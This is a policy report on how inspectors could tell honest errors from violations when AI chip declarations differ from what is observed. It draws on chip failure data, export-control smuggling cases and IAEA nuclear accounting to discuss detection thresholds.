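# Resolving discrepancies between declared and observed AI compute: honest error or violation

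## What is declared, what is observed, and why the two differ

States that agreed to limit AI development would need to know what computing hardware the others hold and what they do with it. Most proposals for such an agreement therefore rely on declarations. In a declaration, a state or a company that runs data centers formally states what AI chips it holds, where they are and what it uses them for. An inspectorate would check declarations by sending people and installing instruments. Inspectors would sometimes find a discrepancy, which is a difference between what they observed and what a party declared, before anyone has judged its cause.

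The cause of a discrepancy is hard to determine. A missing chip may be a clerical error or a sign of a secret data center, and an inspector cannot tell which from the empty slot. Nobody seems to have had to settle such a case for AI under a treaty. Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors, export-control officials and financial auditors have dealt with many similar cases, and the AI proposals borrow especially from the weapons treaties.

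### Chips, clusters and workloads

An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic that machine-learning models need. Operators link these chips into clusters with fast network cables so that hundreds or thousands can work on one job. Engineers count the computation in a job in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Because chips differ in speed, most comparisons convert them into H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100s (a widely used AI chip) with the same processing speed.

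The jobs, or workloads, are mainly of two kinds. Training creates or changes a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. Inference runs a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Proposals mostly try to limit training, because the amount of computation used in training is a rough proxy for how capable the model will be. But most chips that run models can also train them, as noted in the *Summary* of verification research by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. So even an accurate count of chips doesn't show whether they are being used for training or inference.

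### What states would declare

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the same institute, contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Each party would have 120 days to bring every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into facilities known to the inspectorate and to submit a register of those clusters. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the network links between them. The party would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

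Under the draft, inspectors could also require operators to declare what their chips are running. Anyone planning a training run above 10^22 FLOP would have to report it beforehand, with the code, the data and an estimate of the total computation, and wait for approval. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal.

The threshold of 16 chips is low, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose it to fit the training limits. By their estimate, 16 H100s at 50 percent utilization would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Smaller sets of chips could stay outside the declared facilities, so a few chips in an unlisted building would not by itself be a discrepancy unless someone networked them into a larger cluster or rotated them among sites to defeat monitoring.

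Other proposals have fewer or different requirements. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight of them in *How to Catch a GPU*. Seven include a register of chip locations, and five include some reporting of how operators use their compute. Only four set a hard ceiling on training compute, and those ceilings range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, so a training run that seriously violates one proposal could be allowed under another.

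### How inspectors would check

The simplest checks need no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who visit data centers, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none are removed. Serial numbers would show whether the chips in the racks are the ones on the register. A more ambitious method roughly locates each chip by measuring how long messages take to travel between it and servers around the world. This method depends on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

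Inspectors would check how chips are used by measuring power draw, heat and network traffic, and by re-running some of the declared workloads to see whether the results match. Scher and Thiergart combine such checks into what they call compute accounting. The operator keeps a log of what its chips did. Inspectors verify as much of the log as they can, partly by re-running samples in a data center that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the unverified remainder is too small to have included a violation.

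The "observed" side of the comparison is itself partly an estimate, as an example with invented figures shows. A cluster of 1,000 H100s running at half its rated speed performs about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. If inspectors confirm jobs worth 3.4 × 10^24, roughly 4 × 10^23 is unexplained. That is too little for a training run above the draft treaty's main ceiling, but four times its separate limit of 10^23 for further training of an existing model. If the cluster actually ran at 45 percent of its rated speed, the expected total falls to about 3.5 × 10^24 and most of the gap disappears, with no change to the chips or the logs.

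The technical tools for checking declarations are not ready either. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect that states could circumvent the first three, which are technical, until research makes substantial progress, while the other three rely on people and need relatively little preparation. An agreement signed soon would probably have to rely mostly on counts, paperwork, camera footage and testimony.

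Inspectors would see much less outside the declared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, about 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide them. The image classifier behind that estimate missed all four smaller facilities in its sample. The researchers acknowledge that the estimate rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But the draft treaty's threshold is only 16 H100-equivalents, so a declaration without any discrepancy would be weak evidence that a state has no hidden chips.

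### Four kinds of discrepancy

Discrepancies can concern the number of chips, their condition, their location or their use. In each case, an innocent explanation and a violation can both be consistent with the same observation.

If the register lists 5,000 chips at a site and inspectors count 4,960, a clerk may have copied the figure from a purchase order whose last crate never arrived. The forty missing chips may also be running in an undeclared cluster, well above the 16-chip threshold. Global counts raise the same doubt. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further tracing would explain much of the rest but still leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, which could be due to poor public records or hidden data centers. Unless chipmakers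 opened their sales records, inspectors would have to check the first national declarations against figures that uncertain.

Chips also fail, and operators can easily misstate their condition. Suppose an operator reports that 30 chips burned out, but inspectors find no trace of them. Technicians may have scrapped the dead boards without thinking of the treaty, or the operator may have written off working chips and shipped them to a hidden site. Scher and colleagues anticipated this problem, and their draft counts a broken chip as working until the inspectorate has certified its destruction. Under that rule, the operator has broken a procedure in either case and can't use chip failure as an excuse, but inspectors still can't tell from the breach which explanation is true.

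A discrepancy of location can start with a cooling failure. The operator moves its racks to another building over a weekend, and the inspectorate learns of the move late. The draft allows emergency transfers, with notice "as soon as practicable". An operator that is cheating could produce the same record by moving chips between sites ahead of the inspectors, so that they count the same hardware twice. Chips missing from their documented locations are already a problem in export control. Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* describes a crackdown that President Trump ordered on companies suspected of illegally transferring Nvidia chips to China, the third time in 2026 that he had authorized such action.

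Discrepancies in use are the hardest of the four to interpret. Inspectors might re-run a declared inference job and get a slightly different output, or power meters might show more work than the log records. These discrepancies can have innocent causes, since running the same model twice does not always produce identical results and computers sometimes repeat operations for technical reasons. Baker and colleagues treat both causes as problems that verification must solve. But an operator hiding a training run inside an inference job would leave similar traces. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors can use measurements such as power consumption to tell workloads apart when a capable state is trying to disguise them. They think temporary access to the code would help, but code may be what a state or company least wants to show.

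The classification of a discrepancy is provisional until the inspectorate has tested the operator's explanation. For example, an empty slot is a discrepancy of number if the chip never arrived, of condition if it failed, and of location if someone moved it.

### The two errors

An inspectorate can treat an honest mistake as cheating, or it can accept a false excuse.

A false accusation can do great harm. Under the draft treaty, a party with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence in violation of it could, as a last resort, sabotage or seize chips, or destroy them by military means. Sanctions would normally come earlier, but they are also harmful. The harm can also be more gradual, because a state that expects punishment for every paperwork error has a reason to declare as little as it can.

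If the inspectorate accepts a false excuse, the violator keeps its chips and learns which excuse works. Scher and colleagues consider this by far the worse error because they believe that a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. Readers who think that risk is lower will weigh the two errors differently, and the governments negotiating the text presumably would too.

Better judgment by inspectors reduces both missed violations and false accusations, but when cheating is rare, false accusations are hard to avoid. Suppose that ten of 1,000 discrepancies come from cheating, and that the inspectorate's test catches nine in ten cheats and wrongly flags one in ten honest parties. It will flag nine cheats and 99 honest parties. Although the test looks good, only about one flag in twelve would be correct. A flag therefore makes more sense as grounds for further questions than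 as a verdict.

A treaty can avoid having to determine intent in each case by presuming it in advance. The draft treaty requires parties to assume that unauthorized AI development beyond its training limits is aimed at creating superintelligence. This seems defensible for a training run far over the limit, but it is harsher on an operator who planned to stay just below the limit and overshot. The presumption also does not help determine why a chip is missing, because it does not cover discrepancies in record-keeping.

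Baker and colleagues mention another shortcut, which is for an agreement to treat refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and also to make the refusal a procedural violation in itself. Refusal can be a sign of a violation because an innocent party should usually be able to clear itself. But Scher and colleagues expect that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring of their data centers at all, whatever those centers do, so a refusal from them is weak evidence of a violation.

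### Existing agreements, and what the proposals leave open

No agreement in force by December 2026 appears to require states to declare their AI compute. The closest commitments are recent and much looser. In November the United States and nine partners, including the United Kingdom, Japan and India but not China, signed the San Francisco Declaration. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), it commits them to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology.

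Separately, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that Washington and Beijing would begin talks by November. The two governments have also discussed an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, but in mid-November VOA, citing Reuters, described it as not yet operational. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that after the two presidents met in Shenzhen that month, the US Treasury secretary announced an understanding that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. Press accounts of these arrangements mention no chip register or inspectors.

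The research literature is further along, but most of it is about whether inspectors could detect a violation, and much less is about what should happen once they think they have. Koopmanschap and Barten set aside the institutions that would resolve disputes and penalize violations, and call their design a separate line of research. They count four of the eight proposals they compared as concentrating on verification mechanisms rather than complete agreements. Scher and Thiergart also leave enforcement out of their scope. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concentrate on which agreements states could verify and what equipment that would take. Baker and colleagues write mostly about chips, sensors and staff, but they include an appendix on acting on ambiguous findings.

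Scher and colleagues' draft treaty includes an article on disputes, which sets deadlines for answering a concern and has a council decide whether a violation took place. The article does not set out how the council should tell a violation from an honest mistake.

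## Miscounted, failed and relocated chips

A register of AI chips becomes less accurate after the operator compiles it. New chips arrive, old ones break, technicians swap parts, and leasing companies take back hardware before anyone updates the register. An operator who wanted to hide chips could use any of these events to explain away the discrepancy.

### Counting what arrives

The word "chip" is ambiguous, and that alone can produce a large discrepancy. A die is the piece of silicon itself. The manufacturer seals one or more dies in a package and fixes the packages to a board. If every package contains two dies, a clerk who counts dies will declare twice as many chips as one who counts packages. A clerk who counts boards will declare too few if each board carries several packages.

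Multiplying the number of servers by a fixed number of chips per server can also produce a miscount. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) describes Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois whose older section has 448 Nvidia A100 chips in 106 servers. Some of those servers hold four chips and others hold eight. A clerk who assumed they all held four would declare 424 chips, and an inspector would then find 24 undeclared chips.

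Mistakes like this are fairly easy to recognize because they follow a pattern. The count is off by a factor of two, or by the same number of chips in every server of a given model, and opening a few servers is enough to confirm the mistake. A shortfall of 37 chips out of 5,000 has no such pattern and needs another explanation.

Shipments cause timing errors. A seller may remove chips from its register when they leave the warehouse, while the buyer adds them only after unpacking. If both registers close in between, neither lists the chips. If the seller waits for proof of delivery and the buyer counts from the date of purchase, both registers may list the same chips. Matching serial numbers against the shipping papers resolves both errors once the chips arrive. Until then, the papers are most of the evidence an inspector has. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*,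 notes that locating chips by signal delay offers limited visibility during shipping and warehousing, before the chips are deployed.

Spare chips can cause a sizable miscount. Cui and colleagues projected that keeping working hardware available to a large job 99.9 percent of the time would take about 5 percent more hardware than the job uses. At a site with 20,000 working chips, that would mean 1,000 extra. An operator might honestly leave boxed spares out of a declaration because they are not installed, and power meters would not detect them. The rules would have to explicitly require operators to count boxed chips, and inspectors would have to open the boxes.

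### Faults that pass and chips that die

Operators often say a chip "failed" when it only needed a restart. The difference matters because a restarted chip stays on the register, while a dead one eventually leaves it.

Cui and colleagues collected error logs from Delta's 448 A100s over 895 days and from its 608 H100s over 146 days, 11.7 million chip-hours in all. They counted each burst of identical messages about the same fault as one error, and recorded what engineers had to do to clear each kind of error.

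| Type of error | A100s | H100s | What clears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-management error, often a software bug | 8,863 | 1,737 | Depends on the cause |
| Uncorrectable memory error | 34 | 24 | Reset or reboot |
| Failure to swap in a spare row of memory | 0 | 8 | Reset; engineers replace repeat offenders |
| Error in the link between chips | 1,922 | 0 | Reset or work by staff |
| Chip that its server can no longer reach | 10 | 0 | Reset or work by staff |

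The H100s had almost three memory-management errors per chip in 146 days, and few of those errors can have been fatal to a chip. Of the errors in the table, the eight failures to swap in spare memory are the most likely to have led to a replacement. If each had led to the replacement of a different chip, 1.3 percent of the H100s would have been replaced in that period, or about 3.3 percent a year. The true rate for this fault is probably lower, because a reset clears the error and one bad chip can produce it several times, though other faults would add some losses.

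This rough figure comes from only 146 days of data on one university machine, whose H100s come in a combined unit with an ordinary processor and ran at 41 percent utilization on average. A commercial cluster that trains models around the clock could have a quite different failure rate. Still, if a site with 10,000 chips lost 3.3 percent a year, it would have about 330 dead chips after one year, roughly twenty times the 16-chip threshold in the draft treaty. Honest failures at a large site can therefore be numerous enough to hide a cluster above that threshold.

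Temporary faults also make inspections harder to interpret. Delta's H100 servers were available about 99.3 percent of the time, so an inspector at a site with 1,000 of them should expect around seven to be down on an ordinary day. Cui and colleagues traced one memory error that took a server out of use for 19 hours. If a clerk had removed its chip from the register during that time and forgotten to restore it, the next count would have found a working chip that the operator had declared as failed.

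Replacing chips produces another kind of mismatch. When a technician swaps a dead chip for a spare, the number of chips in the server stays the same but one serial number changes. The draft treaty lets parties update their registers every 90 days, so inspectors at a busy site would regularly find the right number of chips but some wrong serial numbers. The operator's repair log should list each swap, and if it does, the mismatch is just late paperwork. If the log has no entry for an unfamiliar chip, the inspectors have to ask where it came from and where the old one went.

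### How to test a claim of failure

An operator could easily claim that working chips had failed. It could mark 100 of them as dead, openly buy 100 replacements and send the "dead" chips to an undeclared building. The site would pass its next count because every slot would be full. A more careful operator could choose chips with a genuine fault that a reset would clear, such as a memory error, so that each removal had an authentic log entry.

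A violator would not need to take many chips from any one site. Taking 20 from each of 250 sites would yield 5,000. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of about 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run, even from different data centers. This is one reason they prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings.

The most obvious safeguard is to require operators to keep every dead chip until an inspector has seen it. An operator that has shipped working chips elsewhere would then have to produce something in their place, but it could use broken boards from another source if it could attach the right labels. Smugglers have allegedly moved serial-number stickers in this way. A number stored electronically inside the chip is harder to transfer, but a dead chip may not respond when an inspector tries to read it. An operator could also disable a good chip temporarily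 and repair it after the visit. For a suspicious batch, inspectors would probably want an engineer to examine a sample on site.

Manufacturers' return records could provide a check from outside the site. If an operator says it sent back 80 faulty chips, the manufacturer should have received 80 chips with those serial numbers. A match is good evidence if the manufacturer is independent of the operator and its staff are honest. A missing record is weaker evidence that the claim is false, because an operator may scrap chips that are out of warranty, and returns take time to process. The manufacturer is also unlikely to hear from whoever ends up with a chip falsely reported as dead. In WTOP News' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report, Nvidia states that it gives no service or support to systems that smugglers have diverted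 to China. This policy may deter buyers, but it also gives them little reason to contact Nvidia when a chip breaks, which removes one way a missing serial number might turn up.

Destroying failed chips in front of inspectors ensures that the chips can't be used again. A site with 330 failures a year could save its dead chips and have inspectors watch about 80 being destroyed each quarter. The inspectors would still have to confirm that each board being shredded is the one on the register, so the problem of labels remains. Any examination has to happen first, because destruction removes the evidence. Inspectors also can't use this method to verify what happened to chips that the operator says it scrapped last year.

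Inspectors could also compare a site's claimed failure rate with the rates at similar sites. The sites would have to be closely matched, because error rates can differ greatly between chip models even within one machine. On Delta, uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per chip on the H100s as on the A100s, whereas nearly 2,000 link errors occurred on the A100s and none on the H100s. Age, cooling and workload may matter too. An operator who inflated its losses slightly would be hard to catch this way, and a state that inflated them equally at all its sites would distort the comparison. The next section discusses how far a rate must depart from the norm to be statistically meaningful.

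These tests work better together. If inspectors read the electronic serial numbers while the chips still work, they won't have to rely only on stickers to identify them later. Keeping the failed chips lets inspectors examine them, and destroying them afterward prevents anyone from repairing them. Comparing failure rates takes little effort and could help inspectors decide which sites need the other tests.

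### Moves, leases and resale

When an operator says missing chips are in another building, inspectors can avoid counting the same hardware twice by visiting both buildings at once, or by sealing the first before they leave for the second.

Avellar's study of US export controls compares on-site visits with cheaper alternatives. Visits are effective, but they take so much labor and money that she would reserve them for high-risk exports. An auditor could instead direct an employee with a camera through the building, although the operator might stage the scene or generate the video with AI. Measuring signal delay gives almost continuous information at low cost once the chips are running. Avellar suggests using this method first, then sending people or asking for video when something looks wrong.

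Signal delay can locate a chip only roughly. No signal travels faster than light, and in optical fiber a signal covers roughly 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip answers a server over fiber in 10 milliseconds, it is at most about 1,000 kilometers away, because the signal has to travel both ways. An operator can add delay to make a chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer, unless they have copied the chip's secret key to a device nearby. The method can therefore support a claim that a chip is still in Malaysia, for example, but not that it moved to a building across the street. A switched-off chip sends no answer, so the method cannot show whether it is broken, in storage or hidden.

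A finance company may own leased chips that a cloud company operates and a third company rents by the hour. If the owner and the operator both declare the chips, they are counted twice, and if each leaves it to the other, they are not counted at all. A leased chip also stays on its owner's books wherever it is, so the owner's accounts can be correct and still give little information about location. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) relays a CBS News finding that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia. Making whoever controls the building responsible for declaring the chips in it would avoid most of this confusion.

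Resale creates a similar problem, except that the first owner no longer has any reason to track the chip. The seller removes the chip from its register, and unless the buyer has to enter it in another, the last record is an invoice. Holding the seller responsible until the buyer registers the chip would at least give the seller a reason to pursue a missing record.

### What the smuggling cases reveal about records

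The United States requires a license to export its most advanced AI chips to China. Recent prosecutions for breaking that rule are about the best public evidence of how chips disappear from the records. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants in five cases. In one case, the shipping papers named Malaysia or Singapore as the destination and appeared valid because exports to those countries did not need a license at the time. The Commerce Department announced in November 2026 that it would require a license for exports to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

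A Texas case involved cruder paperwork. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling after buying or trying to buy $160.8 million worth of H100s and H200s from a supplier in North Carolina. According to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*, Hsu's papers described one shipment as "Computer Servers", and prosecutors estimate about $50 million worth of chips reached China. The supplier's sales records could have been accurate, since it did sell the chips to a company in Texas.

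The warning signs concerned the buyer, so an inspector who looked only at chip counts would have missed them. Hao Global had been inactive for ten years before it started buying in October 2024, and it operated from a vacant office suite. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that prosecutors traced more than $50 million of its funding to companies and people with links to China. In a related case, workers at a New Jersey warehouse allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a nonexistent brand, "SANDKYAN". An undercover agent was watching them, and federal agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day.

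Inspectors in Taiwan apparently saw decisive evidence that a data center could not hold the servers a buyer had declared. In August 2026, prosecutors charged a group of managers and traders over servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* give different numbers of defendants. According to Tom's Hardware, a trading firm called Flying Tiger Tech ordered 130 servers from Supermicro, an American manufacturer, and declared that it would use them in Taiwan. The order's size triggered a site inspection. In September 2025, the inspectors visited a working data center that did not have the racks, power or bandwidth for 130 such servers, and Flying Tiger had only a price quotation for the space, not a lease.

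Nobody objected, and Supermicro approved the sale. An Nvidia sales manager allegedly told headquarters that the inspection was complete, and a Supermicro manager who learned where the servers were going allegedly took a share of the commissions. Of the first 74 servers, 16 went straight to China, 50 through Indonesia, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. The scheme collapsed when the defendants declared the other 56 for export to Japan and had to apply for a permit. Anyone willing to stop it could have done so months earlier by comparing the order with the building's electricity supply.

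The largest case also involves Supermicro. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers and posed as their final user while many of them went on to China. The accused are Supermicro's co-founder Wally Liaw, its Taiwan manager Steven Chang and a broker, Willy Sun; the company is not a defendant. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, Chang remains at large, and Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, as The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports.

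Supermicro's own checks had found nothing conclusive. Fortune (2026) reports that a Supermicro board member reviewed 11 export transactions in 2024 and saw no evidence of diversion, although dates in the court records suggest the scheme was already running. As orders increased, compliance staff grew suspicious and put shipments on hold. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Liaw and Chang got the holds lifted, and Chang helped produce false leases to show that the buyer had enough data-center space.

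A stricter audit followed in August 2025, covering 2,107 units in three warehouses. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*, recounts the allegation that the conspirators filled the buyer's warehouses with non-working replica servers. The audit ran smoothly while Supermicro's compliance worker was elsewhere, being entertained at the buyer's expense. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, Sun and another broker allegedly loosened serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moved them onto the replicas, and surveillance cameras recorded them doing it.

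The count apparently matched, so the auditors had no discrepancy to investigate. Switching on a handful of servers would probably have exposed the replicas. It was also odd for a company to spend so much on servers and leave them in boxes. Inspectors who stop once the count matches would miss both clues.

These cases are a biased sample because they exclude smugglers who were never caught. They also involve private parties who had to deceive at least one government. A state that broke a treaty could issue genuine customs papers, put real chips in the warehouse for the day of the visit, and order the manufacturer to confirm the returns.

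## How large a difference must be before it matters

An inspectorate can't pursue every discrepancy with the same effort, so it needs a way to decide which ones are serious. Nuclear inspectors compare a discrepancy with the amount of material a violator would need and with the error they would expect from honest measurement. Inspectors can work out similar figures for AI chips and the computation they perform.

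### Material unaccounted for

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that states do not divert material to weapons. Operators keep accounts for each area of a plant and periodically measure everything in it. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) defines material unaccounted for (MUF) as the difference between the amount in the books and the amount the operator measures:

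MUF = opening inventory + increases − decreases − closing inventory

If an area starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg, ships 795 kg and ends with 99 kg, its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 6 kg. A negative MUF means the operator found more plutonium than the books showed.

Material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero for items that can be counted, such as fuel assemblies, and any other figure should be investigated. Powders and liquids have to be weighed and chemically analysed, and every measurement has some error. The operator combines these errors into a standard deviation, which is roughly the typical size of the error in MUF. The IAEA's benchmark for this standard deviation is 1 percent of the material for plants that separate plutonium from used reactor fuel, 0.2 percent for uranium enrichment and 25 percent for waste stores. At a separation plant that processes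 800 kg of plutonium, 1 percent is 8 kg, so a MUF of 6 kg would be unremarkable.

Inspectors test whether material unaccounted for (MUF) is too far from zero for measurement error to explain. If they raise an alarm at two standard deviations, an honest plant will trigger it in about one test in 22. At three standard deviations, it will do so in about one in 370. The IAEA generally sets this false alarm probability, the chance of an alarm when nothing has gone missing, at a low value such as 1 percent before running the test. Inspectors who chose the limit afterward could pick one that raises an alarm against a state they already suspected.

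The other figure is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium it is 8 kg, which includes unavoidable losses in manufacturing. It is a goal for detection, not an allowance, so a state that takes 7 kg has still broken its obligations.

At the example plant, the standard deviation happens to equal the significant quantity, 8 kg. If inspectors look only for losses and accept a 1 percent false alarm probability, they will raise an alarm at about 19 kg. Removing 8 kg would trigger the alarm only about 9 percent of the time. The loss would have to be about 29 kg, or 3.6 standard deviations, for inspectors to have a 90 percent chance of detecting it. At a plant ten times as large with the same relative precision, it would have to be about 290 kg.

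Critics have long raised doubts about such plants. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* cites a 1990 paper in which Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described the technical and political obstacles the IAEA faced there.

A state could exploit measurement error without falsifying its records. It could remove some plutonium and truthfully report a smaller closing inventory, so that the loss looked like ordinary material unaccounted for (MUF). It could also take the material in small portions, which the IAEA calls protracted diversion. If it instead kept the missing material in its records, inspectors would have to measure the containers to detect the loss. According to the glossary, an operator can also use entries for waste, radioactive decay and similar losses to bring MUF to any value if nobody verifies them.

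### The missing plutonium at Tokai

In January 2003, Japan's science ministry announced that a plant in Tokai, north of Tokyo, had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than expected since it opened in 1977. The ministry denied that anyone had illicitly removed plutonium, according to The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003). Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the missing amount was enough for 25 bombs. The shortfall averaged about 8 kg, or one significant quantity, a year.

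The 206 kg was the difference between the amount of plutonium calculated to be in the used fuel and the amount the plant extracted, so it was not MUF in the strict sense. The ministry said it was difficult to estimate how much plutonium forms as a reactor consumes uranium.

In April the ministry reduced the figure to 59 kg. According to the Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003), the ministry said that about 106 kg had gone into highly radioactive liquid waste, 29 kg had decayed in storage, and 12 kg had probably stuck to discarded fuel tubes. It blamed the discrepancy on a computational error and said that the IAEA had endorsed its findings.

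The explanation rested partly on independent sampling. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the IAEA had inspected the plant since 1977 and agreed with Japan in 1996 to sample the liquid waste at random. It gave Japan the results in 1998, and they differed from the operator's declarations. The IAEA, the Japanese authorities and the operator then worked on better measurements while the plant was shut down. The sampling mattered because waste and decay explained most of the shortfall, and a state could also use these entries to conceal a diversion.

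Whether the remaining 59 kg was suspicious depends on how the errors combined. The plant should have extracted about 7,100 kg over roughly 25 years. If each year's measurement had an independent error of 1 percent, the errors would partly cancel, and their total would have a standard deviation of about 14 kg. A shortfall of 59 kg would then be more than four standard deviations from zero. But if the same faulty method caused a 1 percent error in the same direction every year, the errors would add up to about 71 kg, and 59 kg would be within the expected error. The long-running mismeasurement of the waste was an error of this kind. Repeating a measurement does not reduce such errors, so someone has to check the method against an independent standard.

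The IAEA said it remained confident that nobody had diverted material from Tokai. But the ministry did not say in its account where the last 59 kg was, which is more than seven significant quantities. The IAEA presumably relied partly on evidence other than the plutonium balance, such as what its inspectors had seen at the plant.

Better measurement is possible, but it can be expensive. *Japan's Plutonium Inventory for 2005*, by CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, reports that Tokai's balance for that year was off by only 0.6 kg, a surplus. At another Japanese plant, which made plutonium fuel, about 70 kg had built up inside the process equipment. Lyman's *Japan's Plutonium Fuel Production Facility* (1998) reports that the effort to reduce this to less than 10 kg took several years and cost $100 million.

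### A significant quantity for chips

To find a significant quantity for chips, one can start from the training run that an agreement prohibits and work out how many chips it would take. The computation that a cluster performs is

C = N × r × u × t

where N is the number of chips, r is the rated speed of each, u is the fraction of that speed they achieve (their utilization), and t is the time they run. An H100 is rated at roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40 percent utilization for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP. A run of 10^25 FLOP would therefore take about 3,200 chips, and a run of 10^24 about 320.

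The size of difference that matters depends heavily on the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in four proposals: the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. Two of these also cap the processing speed of a cluster. The table converts the limits into H100s.

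| Proposal | Ceiling on training (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days | Cap on cluster speed, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 320 | None listed |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | 3,200 | None listed |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 320,000 | 10,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 320,000 | 100,000 |

Where a proposal limits both training compute and cluster size, the limit that corresponds to fewer chips is the better significant quantity. For example, *A Narrow Path* would make a cluster of more than 10,000 H100s illegal, even though 10,000 H100s would need almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP at 40 percent utilization. A proposal may also need more than one significant quantity. Both *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* require a license for training above 10^25 FLOP, so 3,200 hidden chips would be enough for a serious unlicensed run. Scher and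 colleagues' lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing model corresponds to about 32 chips.

The 90-day value for t matches the interval between register updates in the draft treaty, but a hidden cluster would not stop when the next update was due. A better value is the time the cluster could run before inspectors were likely to find it. If that is a year, the significant quantity for 10^24 FLOP falls from 320 chips to about 80. Similarly, the IAEA decides how quickly inspectors must detect a loss by estimating how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon components. It estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and one to three months for plutonium still in used fuel.

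Any such figure is open to dispute. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* includes estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that a weapon needs between 1 and 6 kg of plutonium, depending on its explosive power and the skill of its designers. The figure for chips would also become outdated. Counting in H100-equivalents easily accounts for faster chips, but better training methods are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such methods to reduce the computation needed for dangerous capabilities. If that happens, negotiators would have to keep lowering both the limits and the significant quantity.

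### Counted chips and estimated computation

Inspectors can count chips one by one, as they can fuel assemblies. If 40 of the 5,000 chips on a register are missing, that is less than 1 percent, but measurement error does not explain the gap, and someone has to account for each of the 40. Inspectors can therefore ask about even one missing chip, and use the significant quantity to help decide which missing chips to pursue first.

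Inspectors can only estimate a data center's total computation, as they do with plutonium in solution. The accounting is simpler than for plutonium in one respect, because a data center can't store unused computation and so has no opening or closing inventory. The unexplained amount is the estimated output minus the workloads inspectors have confirmed.

That amount needs an error band. In the earlier example of 1,000 H100s, inspectors estimated an output of 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and confirmed 3.4 × 10^24. Suppose the estimate has a standard deviation of 5 percent, or 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The gap of 4 × 10^23 is then about 2.1 standard deviations, which would trigger an alarm if the inspectorate had set its limit at two standard deviations but not at three.

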